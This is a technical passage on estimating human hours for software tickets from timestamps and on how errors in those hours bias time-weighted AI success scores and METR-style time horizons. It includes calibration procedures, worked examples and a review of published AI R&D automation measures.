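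Forecasts by engineers who know the code are another alternative to reconstructing hours from timestamps. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' forecasts correlated with the reported times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. These correlations aren't directly comparable with the Jira figures because they use hours rather than log hours and because developers had to break up most large tasks.

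A researcher could also test the timestamp methods on data like Anthropic's. Open-source projects publish their commits, so the researcher could link each ticket to its commits, run git-hours on them and compare the result with the tracked time.

### A calibration procedure

A builder who can measure the hours spent on some tickets can use them to correct the estimates for the rest. These measurements need to come from the same teams, because published studies are unlikely to supply them. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that studies define task time so differently that readers can usually compare only whether it rose or fell.

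1. Draw a random sample of tickets within each team and within bands of expected length. Take extra tickets from the longest band.
2. Have the engineers note start times, stop times and interruptions, and record the screen for some of the tickets as a check.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the logarithm of the true hours from everything the timestamps offer.
4. Leave out one engineer at a time, refit the regression on the others and predict the missing engineer's tickets.
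5. Apply the regression to the test items and publish an interval for each one.

Sampling by band matters because long tickets are rare but account for much of the work. Suppose the median ticket takes 4 hours and the natural log of hours is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5. A simple random sample of 60 tickets would contain about four that took over 40 hours, yet such tickets would account for about half of all hours. An engineer's forecast is good enough for assigning tickets to bands, since a wrong forecast only makes the sample less efficient. The measuring period also has to be long enough for the long tickets to finish.

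The regression for step 3 might be

ln(true hours) = a + b₁ ln(session hours) + b₂ ln(working hours in progress) + b₃ ln(coding lead) + b₄ ln(changed lines) + team effect

The builder can add reviews, the number of commits and a model's estimate from the ticket text as predictors. With only a hundred measured tickets, a regression with many predictors will fit noise in the sample, so it needs a penalty on large coefficients. The builder also needs to add a small constant to zero values before taking their logarithms.

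Taking the exponential of a predicted log gives the typical hours for such a ticket, which are lower than the average hours because a few tickets run very long. If the log errors are normal with standard deviation σ, multiplying by exp(σ²/2) converts typical hours to average hours. With σ at 1.1, this raises the estimate by 83%. The correction matters for total hours. It cancels out of the time-weighted score when σ is the same for all items, but not if one team's estimates scatter more than another's.

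The test has to hold out all the tickets of some engineers, because people differ in how often they commit and how they log their time. If some of an engineer's tickets are in the fitting data, the regression can partly fit that person's habits and will look more accurate than it would be for an engineer outside the data. The builder should report all three measures of agreement for the held-out tickets, separately for short and long ones, and compare them with two baselines: equal hours for every ticket and an estimate from the text alone.

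The held-out errors also give an interval around each estimate. Assuming normal errors again, the 80% interval runs from the typical estimate divided by exp(1.28σ) to the typical estimate multiplied by exp(1.28σ). For an estimate of 6.5 hours, a σ of 1.1 gives an interval from 1.6 to 27 hours, while a σ of 0.4 gives about 4 to 11. If far fewer than 80% of the held-out tickets fall inside their intervals, the intervals are too narrow. An anonymous label for each ticket's engineer is also worth publishing, because errors on one person's tickets tend to be in the same direction.

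With σ at 1.1, even 60 measured tickets give the typical ratio only to within a factor of about 1.3, and 20 tickets give it to within a factor of about 1.6. The uncertainty is larger if the tickets come from only a few engineers.

Nobody can go back and time an old ticket, which is the hardest part of this check. If the team kept careful worklogs before 2025, the builder can calibrate on those. Otherwise the sample has to be new tickets that engineers complete without agents, and the engineers who volunteer may not be typical. METR thinks that developers' reluctance to work without AI and its cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour both affected who took part in its second experiment.

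The relationship between timestamps and hours may also have changed since the old tickets closed. The timesheet patent mentions that developers get faster as they learn a technology and slower as the code decays. A calibration from 2026 therefore needs to be checked against at least a few trustworthy worklogs from the earlier period.

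## How errors in hours change a time-weighted AI score

An error common to every ticket cancels out of a time-weighted score. The score changes only when a method's errors differ between the tickets the AI system solved and those it didn't.

### The odds rule

Let T₁ be the true hours of all the solved items and T₀ the true hours of all the unsolved ones. The true score is T₁/(T₁ + T₀), and its odds are T₁/T₀. Now define two overstatement factors:

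m₁ = reconstructed hours of the solved items / T₁

m₀ = reconstructed hours of the unsolved items / T₀

Each is an average of the reconstruction ratios weighted by true hours, so a 30-hour ticket counts 30 times as much as a one-hour ticket. The reported score is m₁T₁/(m₁T₁ + m₀T₀), which means that

reported odds = true odds × m₁/m₀

Suppose the true score is 40%, so the ratio of solved to unsolved hours is 2 to 3. If the method inflates the hours of unsolved items three times as much as those of solved items, the ratio becomes 2 to 9 and the reported score is 18%. If it inflates the hours of solved items three times as much, the ratio becomes 2 to 1 and the score is 67%. Only the relative inflation matters, so factors of 1 and 3 give the same score as factors of 10 and 30.

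Scores near the middle move the most. The threefold error that takes 40% down to 18% takes 95% down only to 86%.

A builder who has measured the hours for some tickets can apply the rule by running the AI system on them and totaling the measured and estimated hours separately for solved and unsolved tickets. Suppose the solved tickets took 50 hours and the method estimates 100, while the unsolved ones took 200 hours and the method estimates 300. Then m₁ is 2, m₀ is 1.5 and their ratio is 1.33, so a reported score of 40% on the full test set would correspond to a true score of about 33%. This correction can be unreliable because the sample may include only two or three long tickets that the system solved, and m₁ then depends mostly on those.

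The rule gives a worst case even without measured hours. If every reconstruction ratio is within a factor of 2 of the typical one, m₁/m₀ is between 1/4 and 4, so a true score of 32% could come out anywhere from 11% to 65%. The extremes require the hour estimates for all the solved items to err in one direction and those for all the unsolved items to err in the other, so the likely error in the score depends on what causes the errors in hours.

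### One test set, several errors

In a hypothetical test set of 100 items, 80 took one hour each and 20 took 16 hours each. The system solves 80% of the one-hour items and 20% of the 16-hour items, or 68 items in total. Those 68 items account for only 128 of the 400 hours, so the true time-weighted score is 32%.

| Error in the hours | Short item | Long item | m₁/m₀ | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
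| None | 1 h | 16 h | 1 | 32% |
| All hours doubled | 2 h | 32 h | 1 | 32% |
| 24 working hours of waiting added to every item | 25 h | 40 h | 3.6 | 63% |
| Compression: true hours to the power 0.6 | 1 h | 5.3 h | 1.8 | 46% |
| Cap of 8 hours | 1 h | 8 h | 1.4 | 40% |
| First half-hour of every item missed | 0.5 h | 15.5 h | 0.8 | 27% |
| Same hours for every item | 4 h | 4 h | 4.5 | 68% |
| Unsolved long items doubled, others exact | 1 h | 16 h or 32 h | 0.5 | 20% |

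The waiting time is nearly the same as the 24 hours in the invented ticket's open-to-merge interval when the author wasn't working on it. Counting it as work makes the estimate for a short item 25 times too long, but the estimate for a long item only 2.5 times too long. This removes most of the information in the weights and nearly doubles the score, because the system solves mostly short items.

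Compression works the same way but less severely, and a log correlation doesn't reveal it.

A commit-based method that ignores the half-hour of work before the first commit makes the system look worse instead, because it leaves out half of a short item's time but only 3% of a long item's.

All these errors except the last depend only on an item's length. They would not change the score if the system solved the same share of items at every length, because m₁ and m₀ would then be equal. The error in the last row could arise if vague tickets lead to long discussions in review and the AI system fails to solve them. The method would then be accurate on average for short tickets and for solved long ones, and a builder who checked it only on tickets with clear descriptions would not find the error.

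These errors can also reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose a second system solves half of the short items and 35% of the long ones. Weighted by true hours, it scores 38% and the first system scores 32%. The first system moves ahead under either error, by 63% to 46% when waiting time is included and by 46% to 41% when hours are compressed.

Including waiting time can also make a large improvement on long items look modest. If a new version of the first system still solves 80% of the short items but now solves 60% of the long ones, its true score doubles to 64%. The score with waiting time included rises only from 63% to 74%.

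### Random errors

Errors that have nothing to do with whether the system solved an item tend to cancel. To see how well, let wᵢ be item i's share of the true hours and sᵢ its outcome, 1 or 0. If the log errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, then to first order

SD of the reported score ≈ √(e^(σ²) − 1) × √(sum of wᵢ² (sᵢ − S)²)

The first factor is the scatter of the hours as a fraction of their mean. The second describes how the hours and outcomes are spread over the items, and it simplifies to √(S(1 − S)/n) for n items of equal length.

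For 100 equal items and a score of 40%, the second factor is 4.9 points. If the typical error is a factor of 2, σ is 0.69, the first factor is 0.79, and the score has a standard deviation of about 4 points. A typical error of a factor of 3 raises the standard deviation to about 7.5 points. The approximation gets less accurate as the errors grow, because a score can't go below 0% or above 100%.

These figures are small compared with the errors on single tickets. The 4.9 points are the sampling error from having only 100 items, and would remain even if every item had been timed exactly. Combining sampling error with the errors in hours gives 6.2 points for a factor of 2 and 9 points for a factor of 3. So a builder whose errors in hours are random and no larger than a factor of 2 would gain more from adding items than from improving the hours.

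Long items weaken this cancellation because the shares wᵢ enter the formula squared. In the invented set, each long item has 4% of the hours and each short item has 0.25%. Random errors of a factor of 2 give a standard deviation of 6 points, and the 20 long items account for 97% of the variance. With equal lengths and the same score, the standard deviation would be 3.7 points, so the 100 items provide only as much precision as 38 items of equal length.

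The problem is clearest when we add one ticket that took 100 hours. The true score is 46% if the system solves it and 26% if it doesn't. If the system does solve it, doubling the estimate for that ticket raises the score to 55%, and halving the estimate lowers the score to 40%.

Errors shared by several tickets can change the score more than independent errors, as when one engineer commits rarely and all of that engineer's hours come out too low. Suppose two engineers each did ten of the 20 long items. If the system solved two items from each engineer, shared errors affect the score no more than independent ones, because the hours for each engineer's solved and unsolved items are too high or too low together. But if all four solved items came from one engineer, an error of a factor of 2 per engineer gives the score a standard deviation of about 10 points.

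Correcting the hours by regression can introduce a bias that the raw hours didn't have. A regression that predicts true hours from weak evidence pulls its predictions towards the average, because that best limits the error on each ticket. Suppose it predicts 2 hours for the short items in the invented set and 12 for the long ones. The total is still 400 hours, but the score is 44% instead of 32%. Scores from raw hours with purely random errors would scatter around 32%.

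The remedy is to run the AI system on the measured tickets too and add its success or failure to the regression as a predictor. Among tickets with similar timestamps, the ones the system failed probably took longer, and the regression needs this predictor to weight them properly. This makes the hours specific to one system, which is awkward for a public test set. A builder comparing several systems can include all their outcomes in one regression and use the same hours for every system.

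### Errors in a time horizon

A time horizon uses hours differently, and a common factor doesn't cancel. METR (2026), in a March note on how modelling assumptions affect its results, gives the curve it fits for each AI system. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task in human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If all the hours double, the same curve fits with h doubled, so the reported horizon doubles as well. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), and it doubles too.

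Counting waiting time as work distorts the score far more. If every task includes an extra 24 hours of waiting, a system that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks appears to do so on 26-hour tasks, which makes its time horizon look 13 times its true length.

Random errors flatten the curve. Some of the tickets that seem to have taken ten hours really took three, so the system does better on them than it should. Some that seem to have taken one hour really took three, so it does worse. If the logarithms of the true hours have a standard deviation s, and the random log errors have a standard deviation σ, the slope shrinks by roughly the attenuation factor

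λ = s² / (s² + σ²)

This factor is exact for fitting a straight line but approximate for a success curve, which flattens slightly more. With s at 1.5, a factor-of-2 error gives a λ of 0.82 and a factor-of-3 error gives 0.65. The flattening is much worse when the tickets in the test set vary less in length. If s is only 0.7, which puts two thirds of the tickets within a factor of 2 of the typical one, a factor-of-3 error gives a λ of 0.29, so the fitted slope is less than a third of the true one and means little.

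The flattening moves every horizon away from the typical length L of the tasks in the set. If the log hours are normal, then

observed horizon ≈ L × (true horizon/L)^(1/λ)

Here are two systems with a true β of 1, on tasks with a typical length of 4 hours and an s of 1.5:

| | True | Error of a factor of 2 | Error of a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, 50% horizon | 4 h | 4 h | 4 h |
| System A, 80% horizon | 1 h | 45 min | 29 min |
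| System B, 50% horizon | 16 h | 22 h | 34 h |
| System B, 80% horizon | 4 h | 4 h | 4 h |

For a system in the middle of the test set, random errors leave the 50% horizon alone and cut the 80% horizon. For a system near the top of the set, they mainly inflate the 50% horizon. (The extra flattening would lower both systems' 80% horizons a little further.)

METR compared repeated timings of the same tasks and found that about 80% of single timings were within a factor of 3 of the true length, taken as the geometric mean of the timings. The log errors of these timings had a standard deviation of 0.78. Averaging n timings divides that by √n, so four people timing one task would halve it. For lengths that a researcher had estimated, 80% were within a factor of 4, and the log errors had a standard deviation of 1.05.

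To see what these errors do, METR used a technique called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It works in three steps:

1. Add further random noise to the task lengths, in 200 simulated datasets for each level of noise, and refit the horizon every time.
2. Fit a curve that relates the amount of added noise to the change in the horizon.
3. Extend the curve backwards, past the data as they are, to the point where the noise would be zero.

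For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest system on METR's list at the time, this lowered the 50% horizon from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise had little effect on the 50% horizon but consistently lowered the 80% horizon.

METR emphasises that extending a curve to where there is no data is risky. When it added about as much noise to the task lengths as they already contain, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. METR therefore suggests that a correction might lower the strongest systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. When it forced every system to have the same slope, the correction for Opus 4.6 was only 6%, as expected, since a shared slope can't flatten for one system alone.

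A builder who knows σ can also correct a horizon by reversing the formula above:

corrected horizon ≈ L × (observed horizon/L)^λ

Here λ is 1 − σ²/V, where V is the variance of the logarithms of the reconstructed hours. For system B, with an error of a factor of 3, this corrects the horizon from 34 hours back to 16. If the builder mistakenly puts the error at a factor of 2.5, the corrected horizon is 20 hours, and at a factor of 3.5 it is 13. The correction therefore needs an accurate σ, which a builder has to estimate from tickets with measured hours.

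The alternative is to fit the horizon curve to hours that a regression has already pulled towards the average. This largely removes the flattening, provided the measured tickets resemble the test items. But the same pull biases a time-weighted score, so a builder who publishes both the score and a horizon may need two sets of hours.

Timestamps can make a long ticket look very short, and an AI system's failure on such a ticket can distort the fitted curve. METR found that a few failures on very short tasks flatten the curve a lot, because it predicts near-certain success there. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to perfect success on every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change made the system look better on those tasks. Under DX's settings, any ticket with one squashed commit counts as 15 minutes. If the real work took three days and the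 system fails, the ticket enters the fit as a failure on a 15-minute task.

METR's own hours are also less reliable for long tasks. In its enlarged task suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, and the rest are estimated (METR, 2026). METR expects most of the longest times to be overestimates, since the highest values in noisy data usually are. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Still, METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than this noise, often a factor of 2 in either direction. In a separate post on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) says that many people overstate the precision of its measurements.

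### Whose hours

A time-weighted score depends on who did the work, even when the hours are exact. On the internal tickets in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

The choice between maintainers' and contractors' hours could have a large effect on a time-weighted score, because the ratio between them ranges from 5 to 18. If the ratio were the same for every ticket, the score wouldn't change. Suppose the hours in the invented test set are a maintainer's, and a contractor would take 18 times as long on the short items and 5 times as long on the long ones. The hours become 18 and 80, and the score rises from 32% to 48%. If the two ratios are swapped, the hours become 5 and 288, and the score falls from 32% to 24%.

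The first case seems more likely. A newcomer has to learn how the code is organised before fixing anything, which probably takes a similar amount of time for a small fix and a large one. Weights based on newcomers' hours would then be more even across tickets than weights based on maintainers' hours, and would usually favour a system that does best on short tickets.

If one group of workers takes several times as long as another, a time horizon based on their hours is longer by the same ratio. Timestamps record the hours of people who knew the code, so a one-hour horizon from old tickets could correspond to a horizon of 5 to 18 hours based on contractors' times. A difference between a horizon from a company's own tickets and METR's published ones may therefore reflect the kind of worker timed rather than the AI systems tested.

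The claim being made determines which worker's hours to use, as it does for authors and reviewers, so the builder should state whose hours the score uses.

### What published measures use

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much research and engineering their systems do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing data, mostly from capability tests, may not reflect real automation, and proposes tracking other measures, such as how researchers spend their time. The published figures treat human time in several ways.

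OpenAI avoids weights by grouping its researchers' tasks by the estimated time a person would need and reporting a success rate for each group. An AI classifier judges the outcomes. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose in several groups between January and July 2026.

Reporting by group has a real advantage. A reader can see whether a system handles long work without trusting a sum that a few tickets dominate. But errors in the hours still put tasks in the wrong group, and this does the most harm where true members are few. In the invented test set, put the boundary at four hours and let the errors be a factor of 3. About 10% of the items then land on the wrong side:

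| Group | Items in it | Success rate | Rate with true hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 hours | 72 short, 2 long | 78% | 80% |
| Over 4 hours | 18 long, 8 short | 38% | 20% |

The success rate for long tasks nearly doubles because short tasks are much more common, while the rate for short tasks barely changes. An apparent success on a long task may be a success on a short task whose hours were overestimated.

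Task outcomes can also need checking. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. If a person intervened in a six-hour task, a time-weighted score that credits the system with all six hours also credits it with that person's work.

Anthropic has published a measure much closer to S, "effective AI coverage", which is the share of a worker's duties, weighted by time, that AI could successfully perform. It weights Claude's success rate by how often workers do each task and how long the task takes. Compared with counting the tasks for which people use Claude, this makes data entry keyers and radiologists look more affected by AI and software developers less affected. Its hours are for kinds of tasks in an occupation, but a test builder needs hours for particular tickets. The wider set of usage measures in *Economic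 primitives*, a report by Anthropic (2026), comes from asking Claude questions about users' conversations.

The company's R&D Automation Index is harder to compare. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

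Any such percentage depends on how one counts work. Mint reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, but gives no unit for the 26%. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, also reports a share of the company's R&D without a unit. Suppose Epoch had exactly 60 tasks and an AI system led 16 of them. Counting each task once would give 27%. If those 16 tasks took only 5% of the staff's hours, weighting by hours would give 5%. Unless readers know that the weights are hours, they can't treat the 26% as a share of engineers' time or compare it with a time-weighted score.

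Outside reviewers have to combine several kinds of evidence. When METR reviewed the speed of research at Anthropic, the company supplied test scores for unreleased models, estimates of the models' progress and interviews with researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

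None of these measures weights items by hours estimated from commit, review or tracker timestamps, according to descriptions from their publishers and the press. Anyone who builds a score this way has no established practice to follow, and needs to show readers how much the estimates affect the result.

### What to report

The unweighted success rate should appear next to every time-weighted score because it doesn't depend on hours. In the invented test set, the gap between the unweighted rate of 68% and the time-weighted score of 32% shows that the system does much worse on long items and that the score depends heavily on the weights. If the two figures were 41% and 40%, errors in hours that depend only on an item's length would probably matter little. Success rates for a few length groups help for the same reason.

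The builder should also compute the score under several reconstructions of the hours, such as commit sessions, intervals with the waits subtracted, a calibrated regression and an estimate from the ticket text alone. If these give scores of 30%, 34%, 33% and 45%, the text estimate is the outlier, perhaps because it compresses the range of hours. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share a fault. For example, three estimates from the same commits will all miss an investigation that left no commits.

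For the preferred method, the builder can turn the uncertainty of each ticket into a range for the score:

1. Draw a new number of hours for every ticket from the interval that the calibration gives it.
2. Draw the part of the error that an engineer's tickets share once per engineer, and apply it to all of that engineer's tickets.
3. Calculate the score with the drawn hours.
4. Repeat this a thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 80% of the scores.

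The calibration has to include the system's successes and failures. Otherwise the whole range may be too close to the unweighted rate, and more draws won't correct that. When comparing two systems, the builder should use the same drawn hours for both and report the range of the difference between their scores, since an error in one ticket's hours affects both.

This range measures the uncertainty in the score on these particular tickets. To make a claim about the team's work in general, the builder also needs to account for the choice of tickets by resampling the tickets along with their hours.

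The odds rule also gives the value of m₁/m₀ at which a conclusion would change. Suppose a builder reports 32% and concludes that the system can't yet do half of the team's work. For the true score to be 50%, the method would have to inflate the hours of unsolved items 2.1 times as much as those of solved ones. An open-to-merge interval could easily be wrong by that much, but a calibrated method that had passed a test on held-out engineers probably wouldn't be.

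Publishing the hours and outcome of each item is still necessary, so that readers who distrust the weight of a 100-hour ticket can remove it and recalculate the score.
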